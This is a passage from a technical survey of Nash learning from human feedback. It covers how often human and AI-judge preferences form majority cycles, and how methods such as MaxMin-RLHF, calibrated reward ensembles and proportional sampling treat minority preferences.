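Developers can also leave the model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes this for models whose parameters developers cannot access. Its Best-of-Nash method samples 64 responses, uses a preference model to compare all 2,016 pairs, and finds the equilibrium with a linear program. It then draws the answer from that equilibrium, which is the maximal lottery over the sampled responses. A second method replaces the linear program with mirror-descent updates, which run faster.

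They tested both methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset twice, with the order of the two answers swapped the second time.

| | TL;DR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Mirror descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

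On TL;DR, this performed about as well as fine-tuning the same model with DPO. It shifts computation from training to use, since every prompt needs 64 responses and thousands of comparisons.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove limits on how far the resulting policy can be from the true equilibrium. They measure this with the duality gap, which is how much a rival could gain against a policy and is zero at the equilibrium. For Best-of-Nash, the gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is 1 divided by the probability of the model's rarest response. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For a language model, C is so large that the bound is almost uninformative, because the gap can never exceed 1. The proof does show that the method is limited to choosing among responses the model already gives.

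### Image models

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) adapted INPO to models that generate images from text. For each prompt, the model produced eight images, and five automatic scorers ranked them. The model then learned to prefer the image with the best average rank to the one with the worst. On one set of test prompts, the trained version of SDXL, an open image model, beat the original in 77.0% of comparisons on average, compared with 72.0% for a version trained with DPO. Overall scores were best when training gave equal weight to staying near the reference policy and staying near the previous one, much as intermediate opponents gave the best results in the summarisation experiment.

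The experiment used the same five scorers to choose the training pairs and grade the results, so it mainly shows that the method is good at raising those scores. Even so, the gains were uneven, and on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, the trained model won only 45.8% of comparisons with the original.

### What the benchmarks measure

These experiments test how well a method optimises for a given set of preferences. They are much weaker evidence that the game serves people who disagree, because the preferences in the MNPO and DENPO experiments came from reward models. If a single score decides every comparison, the preferences can't form a cycle, and without a KL penalty the game and a reward maximiser have the same solution. MNPO's and DENPO's gains over other methods must therefore come from more stable training, better exploration or less overfitting.

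The way developers label the pairs removes disagreement too. Hu and colleagues point out that INPO's loss assumes a response preferred by 60% of people wins 60% of the time in the training data. Most implementations instead mark the higher-scoring response as the winner every time, so a narrow preference looks the same as a unanimous one. Hosseini and colleagues used a preference model that compares two responses directly and can in principle represent cyclic preferences, but their evaluation still relied on one AI judge.

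That judge's preferences affect the results. The same DENPO models scored 58% with one judge and 48% with another. An average over many prompts also doesn't show who would have preferred which answer. A ten-point gain on AlpacaEval could come from pleasing everyone more, or from pleasing a majority more and a minority less.

A high win rate against one fixed opponent also does not show that a policy is near the equilibrium, because that depends on how the policy performs against its strongest rival. The 2023 experiment came closer to testing this because it compared all the trained models with one another. The best Nash-MD model won at least 53% of comparisons against each of the 13 others, although a rival outside that group might still have beaten it.

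For a direct test, researchers could take human comparisons in which groups are known to disagree, train one model on them with RLHF and another with NLHF, and ask each group separately to judge the results. The three-colour experiments by Maura-Rivero and colleagues have the right structure, but they use simulated people and one-word answers.

### Use in released models

The evidence described here comes from research models, and the language models among them have at most 9 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues name InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as widely deployed systems built with Bradley–Terry rewards, but name no deployed system that uses NLHF. Some may still use it, since companies rarely publish their full training methods.

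## How often majorities form cycles

The game between policies has the greatest advantage over a single score when majorities form a cycle. When there is no cycle, the equilibrium always gives the Condorcet winner, which a score fitted to majority votes also ranks first. The case for the game therefore depends partly on how common cycles are, especially among the most popular responses.

### When a score can follow every majority

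In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu, Long and colleagues ask when a reward can give the higher score to whichever of two responses a majority prefers. This is a weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry model, because the scores only have to reflect which response the majority prefers, not how large the majority is.

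They prove that, if there are no exact ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. A cycle rules out such a reward, as it did for Ana, Bob and Carla's colours. If there is no cycle, developers can score each response by the number of others it beats. Whenever y beats z, y beats both z and everything z beats, so y's score is higher.

Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

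A cycle among some responses doesn't affect the equilibrium policy if another response beats every alternative in a majority vote. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium policy mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning no response that beats all the others.

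### Three options and random rankings

The oldest model of how often cycles arise is impartial culture, in which each person is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. Three people can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways.

For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each of these preferences needs at least two votes, so the three need at least six in total. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the preferences, so each person must agree with exactly two, and each must reject a different one. The three people must hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, which can happen in six ways. The cycle in the opposite direction adds six more, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

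Adding more people makes a cycle more likely under this model. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, derives the limit of this probability as the number of people grows, and traces the calculation to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952. Each person's ranking determines their answers to three yes-or-no questions: do they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A? A consistent ranking never gives three identical answers, which leaves six equally likely patterns. Any two answers match in two of the patterns and differ in four, so their correlation is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3.

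With many voters, the vote totals on two questions behave like normal variables with the same correlation. The majorities on those two questions then match with probability

s = 1 − arccos(−1/3)/π ≈ 0.392

Write q for the chance that all three majorities match, which is the chance of a cycle. Three pairs of majorities match if there is a cycle, and exactly one pair matches if there isn't. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore 3s = 3q + (1 − q), which gives

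q = (3s − 1)/2 ≈ 0.088

The share of cases with no Condorcet winner rises with the number of options. In simulations with 25 people, it was about 8% with three options, 24% with five and just under half with ten.

These cycles matter less than their frequency suggests, because under impartial culture every contest in a large population is nearly a tie. Among a million people, a typical majority margin is about a tenth of a percentage point. A policy that always gave the same option would lose to its strongest rival by about that much, so mixing options would do very little better.

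Other assumptions give different figures. Liu and colleagues also treated every way of dividing a population among the six rankings as equally likely, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, disproved the suggestion that impartial culture makes cycles most likely. If people hold only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, with equal probability, three people form a cycle 22% of the time, and a large population almost always does, with large margins of about one third. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that close contests also make cycles more likely. When all three contests are nearly tied, the eight possible sets of results become about equally likely, and two of the eight are cycles.

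### Many responses and few raters

Liu and colleagues' main results use the Luce ranking model, which lets some responses be more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight λ. A person picks a first choice, each response having a probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, the chance of the ranking ABC is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%, and the chance of CBA is 5%. When all the weights are equal, the model is the same as impartial culture.

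Liu and colleagues prove that when at least three raters rank n responses, and all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. With three raters and equal weights, for example, 300 responses can be divided into 100 separate groups of three. Each group has a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none does is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or 0.3%.

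They also prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero. For m raters it shrinks roughly as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of raters, rounded up. The rate is n^(−1/2) for three raters, n^(−2/3) for five, and n^(−1) for any even number.

The case of three raters with equal weights shows where the exponent comes from. A response has positions x, y and z in their rankings, measured from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom). A random rival ranks above it for the first two raters with probability xy, and for the other two pairs with probabilities yz and xz. For none of about n rivals to beat the response, these products must be no larger than about 1/n, so each position must be within about 1/√n of the top. A given response meets this condition with probability about n^(−3/2), so the probability that one of the n responses does is about n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2). With m raters,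 a rival needs ⌈m/2⌉ of them to win or tie, and the same reasoning gives the general formula.

Sauermann had already found the exact rate for equal weights and an odd number of raters. For three raters, the chance approaches 2.78/√n, which is about 3% for 10,000 responses. Liu and colleagues extended the rate, up to logarithmic factors, to unequal weights. The chance still goes to zero if some raters hold arbitrary rankings, as long as more than half follow the Luce model.

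### More raters instead of more responses

The results change if the set of responses is fixed and the number of raters grows. Under the Luce model, a random person prefers response y to response z with probability λ_y/(λ_y + λ_z), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with log λ as the score. A large population that follows the Luce model therefore fits a single score almost perfectly, and its majorities prefer the response with the larger weight.

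The cycles in the theorem arise because a few raters don't reproduce the population's preferences. Developers usually treat raters as a sample of a larger population, in which case the cycles are sampling noise. The cycles are real if those few raters are the only people whose views count.

With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, 67% of the population prefers A to B, 67% prefers B to C and 80% prefers A to C. The majority preferences of three raters drawn from this population form a cycle 2.5% of the time, and those of 101 raters do so less than 0.1% of the time. Developers need more raters when the population is more evenly split. They would need about 2,400 to estimate a 52 to 48 split to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

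The limits on the weights matter too. If the largest weight is at most ten times the smallest, each rater prefers the worst response to the best with a probability of at least one in eleven. Every added response is then a serious rival, but most texts a language model could produce are gibberish and would not be. Suppose instead that one response has nine times the combined weight of all the others. Each rater ranks it first with probability 90%, so with three raters it is the Condorcet winner at least 97% of the time, however many responses there are.

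Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few responses. Their theorem is strong evidence that a handful of raters will produce cycles over a large set of comparable responses, but not that whole populations have cyclic preferences.

### Preferences along a line

Cycles cannot occur if people's preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be placed along a line, such as answers ordered from short to long, and each person likes options less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median person's favourite then beats every other option.

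Suppose 30% of people most want a short answer, 25% a medium one and 45% a long one. The median person wants a medium answer. Medium beats short with the votes of the 70% whose favourite is medium or long, and it beats long with the votes of the 55% whose favourite is short or medium. Medium is therefore the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first choices, and the equilibrium policy always gives the medium answer.

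The argument works for any number of options. At least half the population has a favourite at or to the left of the median, and all of them prefer the median option to anything on its right. The same holds with left and right swapped.

With three options, preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that nobody ranks the middle one last. Ana, Bob and Carla's colours cannot be placed this way, because each colour is somebody's last choice. Answers that differ in several ways, such as length, tone and political slant, may not fit on a line either. Some people may also prefer either a one-line reply or a full essay to anything in between.

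### Cycles in elections

Cycles are rare in large elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Contests | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 100% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The two American exceptions were very close. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The maximal lottery would pick Hutchinson 62% of the time, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%. But choosing Hutchinson outright would go against a majority preference by a margin of only 46, out of more than 22,000 votes. In the 2021 Minneapolis council election, the narrowest margin in the cycle was 15 votes.

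The internet polls resemble the training of language models more closely, since they often have many options and few voters. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Some of the polls without one had ties rather than cycles. Ties are a particular problem with an even number of voters, and *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) shows that they make a strict winner noticeably less likely under impartial culture. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, counted cycles separately from ties in an earlier set of polls and found them in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, but only 2.1% of those with at least 100. We would expect this drop if many of the cycles came from small samples, although larger polls may also differ in other ways.

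The frequency of cycles also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined a wide range of rankings, including sports results. In 86% of cases one option beat all the others, and in another 8% some option lost to none but tied with at least one. In the remaining 6% every option lost to another, so there must be a cycle. For rankings of cities, that share was 35%.

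### Cycles in votes on language models

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. In an early set of 33,000 conversations from the site, Lanctot and colleagues found a cycle among three weak models. gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B, which beat chatglm-6b, which beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports the same cycle, but it also finds that GPT-4 beat every other model in its selection. Both analyses use votes from the same site, so the second does not independently confirm the cycle. In a later set of votes, Khalaf and colleagues found that the maximal lottery always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro, although this result hides differences between language groups.

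Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether a single score could explain such votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of winning add up to zero around any loop of models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds broke this rule. Sampling noise alone produced an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, and fewer than one in a hundred simulations reached 4.2%.

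The votes therefore depart from a single score by more than chance would explain, but only slightly. After a correction for noise, the best set of scores loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. The test also doesn't count majority cycles. If A beats B with 73% of the votes, B beats C with 73% and A beats C with 80%, the log-odds break the rule even though every majority agrees with the order A, B, C.

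Votes on whole models can also miss cycles among the answers to a single prompt, which are the cycles that matter for training. This happens because a model's win rate averages over thousands of prompts, and cycles in different directions can cancel out. To estimate these cycles directly, researchers would need many people to compare every pair of the same few responses to one prompt.

### Cycles in AI judges

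Averaging over prompts can hide cycles in an AI judge's preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from sets of three models. Its judgments formed cycles on 4% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8% when they were similar. But when the researchers averaged over all prompts and showed each pair in both orders, they found no cycles among 20 models.

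GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, produced cycles on 21 to 23% of prompts, close to the 25% expected from a judge that flipped a coin for each pair. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell the answers apart and mostly followed biases, such as favouring an answer for its position. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. All of these judges are older than today's leading models.

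These cycles come from one judge's inconsistent choices, so they are not evidence that people disagree. However, a single model can behave like a divided population if it follows different consistent rankings on different occasions, which is how *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains a language model's cycles.

### Disagreement, inconsistency and noise

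A person can be inconsistent for similar reasons. Someone might choose A over B because it is more helpful, B over C because it is more honest, and C over A because it follows the instructions better. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* built its cyclic test data this way, judging each pair on a different criterion. The data test whether a preference model can learn cycles, but they don't show how often people produce them.

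Limited attention can also distort comparisons. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters notice B's advantage over C much more easily than the other differences. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, because B has the higher Borda score (0.64 against 0.60). The game's equilibrium always gives A, so the game improves on the score here even though there is no cycle and the raters share the same values. Uneven attention alone cannot create a cycle in this model, because it weakens majorities without reversing them, but a bias that varies from pair to pair can.

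NLHF uses only the average preference for each pair of responses, so it responds the same way whatever caused a cycle. Developers can investigate the cause by collecting more judgments. A cycle caused by sampling noise should tend to disappear as more people compare the same responses. If individuals form cycles in their own choices, or change their answers when asked again, clearer instructions or more time may help. A cycle that persists in a large sample of people who are each consistent reflects real disagreement. The equilibrium mixture represents such disagreement only in that case.

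## A 51 to 49 split: majority rule, minorities and mixtures of preferences

If 51% of people prefer response A to response B, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always gives A, because A is the Condorcet winner. The 49% who prefer B have no more effect on the policy than 1% would. But if two people in every hundred changed their minds, the policy would switch to always giving B.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a near-tie like this to argue that NLHF and RLHF share a weakness, since both turn a tiny difference in support into a total difference in output. A near-tie is also easy to measure wrongly. If developers ask 1,000 people drawn at random from this population, there is about a one in four chance that most will prefer B.

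### What the KL penalty does to a near-tie

With a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy π* gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ). Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often. Write p for the share of people who prefer A, and a for the probability that π* gives A. The two win rates against π* are

P(A ≻ π*) = a/2 + (1 − a) · p

P(B ≻ π*) = a · (1 − p) + (1 − a)/2

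The difference between them is p − 1/2, whatever the value of a. The log-odds of A are therefore

log(a / (1 − a)) = (p − 1/2) / τ

For RLHF the same calculation gives log(p/(1 − p))/τ. With p = 0.51, the two policies give A this often:

| τ | NLHF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

NLHF gives B more often than RLHF does at each setting, but only because win rates differ by less than scores do, so the same penalty strength τ restrains the policy more. All the variety comes from the penalty rather than the game. With τ at 0.25, NLHF happens to match the near-even split, giving A 51% of the time, but when 90% of people prefer A, it gives A only 83% of the time.

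The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which may not reflect the population's preferences. If the reference policy gives A 10% of the time, then with τ = 0.01 the equilibrium policy gives A only 23% of the time, even though most people prefer A.

### Changing the payoff

A different payoff might protect the minority better. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the first policy receives Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) instead of P(y ≻ y′), where Ψ (psi) can be any function. NLHF is the case Ψ(t) = t. If Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the payoff is the difference between the two responses' scores and the game reduces to RLHF.

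NLHF keeps the equilibrium policy inside the Smith set, which raises the question of which other payoffs do the same. When there are no ties, the responses divide into ordered tiers, and the Smith set is the top tier. Every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. Each tier is either a single response or a set of responses that beat one another in a cycle.

| What the equilibrium policy does | Condition on Ψ |
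|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t < ½, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t > ½ |
| Also mixes responses when there is none | As above, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| Gives only responses in the Smith set | As above, with "=" in place of "≥" |

The conditions in the lower two rows apply when Ψ is continuous at ½.

The condition in the top row is easy to meet, because it concerns only which side of one half a preference falls on. A preference model can therefore be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it gets the direction of each one right. The condition for the Smith set is stricter, because it requires one player's gain to equal the other's loss, measured from the payoff for a tie. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee this, because their predictions for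 y over y′ and for y′ over y need not add up to 1.

Using the logarithm, Ψ(t) = log t, as the payoff can make the equilibrium policy go against the majority. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with 90% of the vote, and a fourth response loses to each of them by 45 to 55. NLHF gives each of the three a third of the time and never gives the fourth. With the logarithm, the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. An equal mixture of the other three averages −1.03 against any member of the cycle, because a 10% vote lowers the payoff far more than a 90% vote raises it, while the fourth response never gets less than log 0.45 = −0.80. Some developers might even like this result, since the fourth response never loses badly, but a majority prefers each of the other three to it.

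None of these payoffs helps the 49%. Any Ψ that meets the condition in the top row makes the policy always give A.

### Why no smooth payoff reproduces the split

Developers might instead want the policy to give A 51% of the time and B 49%. More generally, they might choose a target distribution q over responses and look for a payoff that makes q the equilibrium. For two responses, such a payoff exists:

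| | Rival gives A | Rival gives B |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy gives A** | 1 | −49/51 |
| **Policy gives B** | −51/49 | 1 |

A policy that gives A 51% of the time earns 0.51 − 0.49 × 51/49 = 0 against a rival that always gives A, and also earns zero against one that always gives B. Any other policy earns less than zero against one of these rivals. But this game rewards the first policy for matching its rival's response rather than for giving one that people prefer. With n possible responses, the payoff for matching must also be n − 1, and nobody knows n for a language model.

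Shi and colleagues prove that developers cannot avoid this dependence. They consider payoffs that are constant when the two responses are the same, and otherwise a smooth function f of the ratio q(y)/q(y′). Pairwise comparisons reveal this ratio under the Bradley–Terry model. No such payoff makes q the only equilibrium for every q, unless the payoff can depend on n.

The proof uses the fact that q must get the same payoff against every response to be the only equilibrium. For this to hold for every q, f must have the form f(s) = b + c/s, and the payoff for matching responses must be b − c(n − 1). That payoff is independent of n only if c is zero, but then every payoff in the game is the same, so every policy is an equilibrium.

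### Changing the penalty

The theorem concerns payoffs, so developers can still match a target by changing the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, do this with an ordinary reward model. Their preference-matching RLHF replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety:

maximise E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The best policy gives each response the probability q(y) = e^(r(y))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is because r(y) = log q(y) + log Z, so the objective equals log Z − KL(π ‖ q), which is largest when π = q. If the reward model predicts that 51% of people prefer A to B, this policy gives A 51% of the time when choosing between the two. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other bonus based only on π(y | x) has this effect, apart from added terms that don't change the best policy.

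Standard RLHF with τ = 1 has almost the same solution, but multiplies each probability by π_ref(y). If the reference policy gives B nine times as often as A, the trained policy gives A only 10% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the reference policy usually made one response far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is part of the cause, because the probability of a text shrinks with every word fragment added.

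The reference policy also keeps the output readable. Without it, preference-matching RLHF trained OPT-1.3B, a smaller Meta model, to write gibberish. The text's perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. The bonus for variety gives a little probability to every possible text, and almost all possible texts are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses to which the reference policy gives a high enough probability, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

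They measured success by the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for pairs of responses and the reward model's predictions. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The match is still far from exact, and Llama's answers became more than twice as long.

Preference matching also reproduces the reward model's mistakes. In the example of five people choosing a colour, a policy that exactly matches the fitted scores still answers red most often, although most of the five put blue first.

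### A compromise that the comparisons hide

With only two responses, developers can choose only how often to give each. A third response can offer a compromise. Suppose a population consists of two groups that value three responses as follows:

| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% group | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 40% group | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The larger group ranks the responses A, C, B, and the smaller group ranks them B, C, A. A beats both alternatives by 60 to 40, so the NLHF equilibrium always gives A. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so a policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always gives A too. But C has the highest average value, at 0.8, compared with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

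### Raising the worst-off group's score

To find the compromise, developers need to know how each group values the responses. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer the groups from data that record which rater made each choice. They choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. They assign every rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each model to its raters' choices, and repeat until the assignments stop changing.

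They then train a single policy. At each step, they check which group's average reward is lowest under the current policy and update the policy to raise it, with the usual KL penalty. If we ignore the penalty and take the values as rewards, the policy in the example with groups of 60% and 40% ends up always giving C. The two groups' values add up to 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.6 for C, so no policy can give both groups more than 0.8.

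Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open model, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups that wanted different kinds of answer. The procedure assigned every rater to the correct group within four rounds. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equal in size. Its accuracy fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing, when that group was outnumbered ten to one.

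They then measured how often each trained policy beat the original model by each group's standards:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| RLHF, group 1 ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The test used 50 prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of about seven percentage points. The minority also did better under MaxMin-RLHF in two other pairs of groups, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. But the simulated raters came from two distinct groups, and real populations may not be so clearly divided.

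*MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as prioritising whichever reward is performing worst. The objective does not weight groups by size, so a group of 1% can determine the answer for everyone.

Comparing groups' rewards also requires a common scale, which pairwise choices don't provide. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged. If we subtract 1 from each of the 60% group's scores, that group scores 0 for A and −0.2 for C, while the other group still scores 0 for A and 0.8 for C. The lowest score is now higher under A than under C, so the policy switches to always giving A. Developers must decide what counts as an equally bad outcome for each group before they can say which group is worst off.

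### Several scores without known groups

Many datasets don't record who made each choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses only the share of raters who preferred each response. It fits an ensemble of reward functions whose weights add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and y′, the total weight of the functions that score y above y′ equals the share of people who prefer y. For the 51 to 49 split, two functions are enough for calibration, one with weight 0.51 that scores A higher and one with weight 0.49 that scores B higher.

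Developers train a separate policy on each reward function. For each prompt, they can pick one of these policies at random according to the weights, so both views appear across answers. They can also show several answers together or let users choose a policy.

The ensemble doesn't need one function per person. If developers could copy the rankings of k people drawn at random, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the typical error would be no more than ten percentage points, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They also show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

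The practical method adds one reward model at a time. Each new model learns to predict the current ensemble's errors, and then the developers readjust all the weights. On four datasets, an ensemble of two to four models was closer to the recorded shares than any single reward function could be. This comparison counts only which response a reward function prefers, so a single function is always wrong about a split vote. A Bradley–Terry model can predict a 51 to 49 split correctly, but a policy that maximises its reward always gives A.

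Developers may want to exclude extreme views from the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing the functions that disagree most with the population has a limited effect on calibration. But the test for removal measures only disagreement. If 10% of people disagree with everyone else about every pair, a function that represents them disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, and some versions of the test would remove it.

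### What pairwise shares reveal about first choices

A calibrated ensemble can also misrepresent people's favourites. In the example with groups of 60% and 40%, a majority of 60% prefers A to B, A to C, and C to B. A very different population has exactly the same shares:

| Ranking | Original population | Alternative population |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 60% | 20% |
| B, C, A | 40% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 40% |
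| C, A, B | 0% | 40% |

An ensemble that copies either population is perfectly calibrated. But picking its policies by weight gives A 60% of the time and B 40% for one population, and A 20%, B 40% and C 40% for the other. A method that uses only pairwise shares cannot determine which distribution is right, so it cannot reproduce proportional sampling, which draws a person at random and gives that person's favourite.

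Kim and colleagues derive an upper limit on the share of people who put a response y first. Everyone whose favourite is y prefers it to each alternative, so that share can be no larger than u(y), the smallest share y receives in any comparison. Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to u(y).

For the 51 to 49 split, this gives A exactly 51% of the time. For the population in which 40% share Ana's ranking, 35% Carla's and 25% Bob's, it gives red 40%, blue 35% and green 25%, matching the shares of first choices. The NLHF equilibrium for that population is red 50%, blue 20% and green 30%. In the example with groups of 60% and 40%, the limits are 0.6 for A and 0.4 each for B and C, so the policy gives A 43% of the time and B and C 29% each. C gets a large share although neither group puts it first, because the alternative population would produce the same comparisons. Whichever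 population is real, each response gets at least 1/1.4, or 71%, of its share of first choices.

A proportional policy cannot also be Condorcet-consistent. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, a Condorcet-consistent policy never gives B, but a proportional policy sometimes must. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportionality towards the response with the highest u(y), which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

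The test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional version's picks won 59.9% of comparisons against films chosen at random, compared with 77.8% for RLHF and 77.1% for NLHF. But the proportional version selected every film that was somebody's favourite at a rate of at least 49% of its share of first choices, while RLHF and NLHF never selected some of those films.

The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to choose among ten colours for 1,000 simulated people. With the proportional method, the least well represented colour appeared only 9% as often as its share of first choices would imply. DPO almost never chose at least one of the colours that people ranked first, but it won 85.7% of comparisons with the original model, while the proportional method won 61.6%.

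Proportionality also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. This guarantee covers only the group's favourite, so the group can still gain by misreporting in some cases. Suppose Ana's group values red at 1 and green at 0. Under NLHF, it gains by claiming to prefer blue to red if it values blue above 0.625. Under the proportional method, it still gains from this claim if it values blue above 0.8.

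### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods on the population split into groups of 60% and 40%, without a KL penalty. The last three columns show the expected value of the policy's answer for each group and for the whole population.

| Method | Policy | 60% group | 40% group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, or maximising a Bradley–Terry reward | A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, or maximising average value | C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
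| Proportional sampling | A 60%, B 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Kim and colleagues' policy | A 43%, B 29%, C 29% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Preference-matching RLHF | A 43%, C 33%, B 25% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

A calibrated ensemble that happened to recover the two groups would produce the same policy as proportional sampling. That policy has the lowest average here because it never gives the compromise and often gives people the answer they like least.

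C looks best because both groups value it at 0.8. If they valued it at 0.1, nobody's rankings would change, but C would have the lowest average value. Always giving A would then have the highest average, and the max-min policy would give A half the time and B half the time. The policies in the other four rows of the table would stay the same.

### The case for majority rule

When there are two answers and the model doesn't know who is asking, majority rule gives the most people the answer they prefer. In the 51 to 49 split, always giving A suits 51% of people. Proportional sampling, which gives A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time, suits 50.02% on average (0.51² + 0.49²). The gap is larger for a 90 to 10 split, at 90% against 82%. Proportional sampling gives the minority its preferred answer some of the time, but it disappoints more people overall.

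Majority rule also treats all people equally and all answers equally. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only rule without randomness that does this and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Under majority rule, nobody can gain by misreporting which of two options they prefer.

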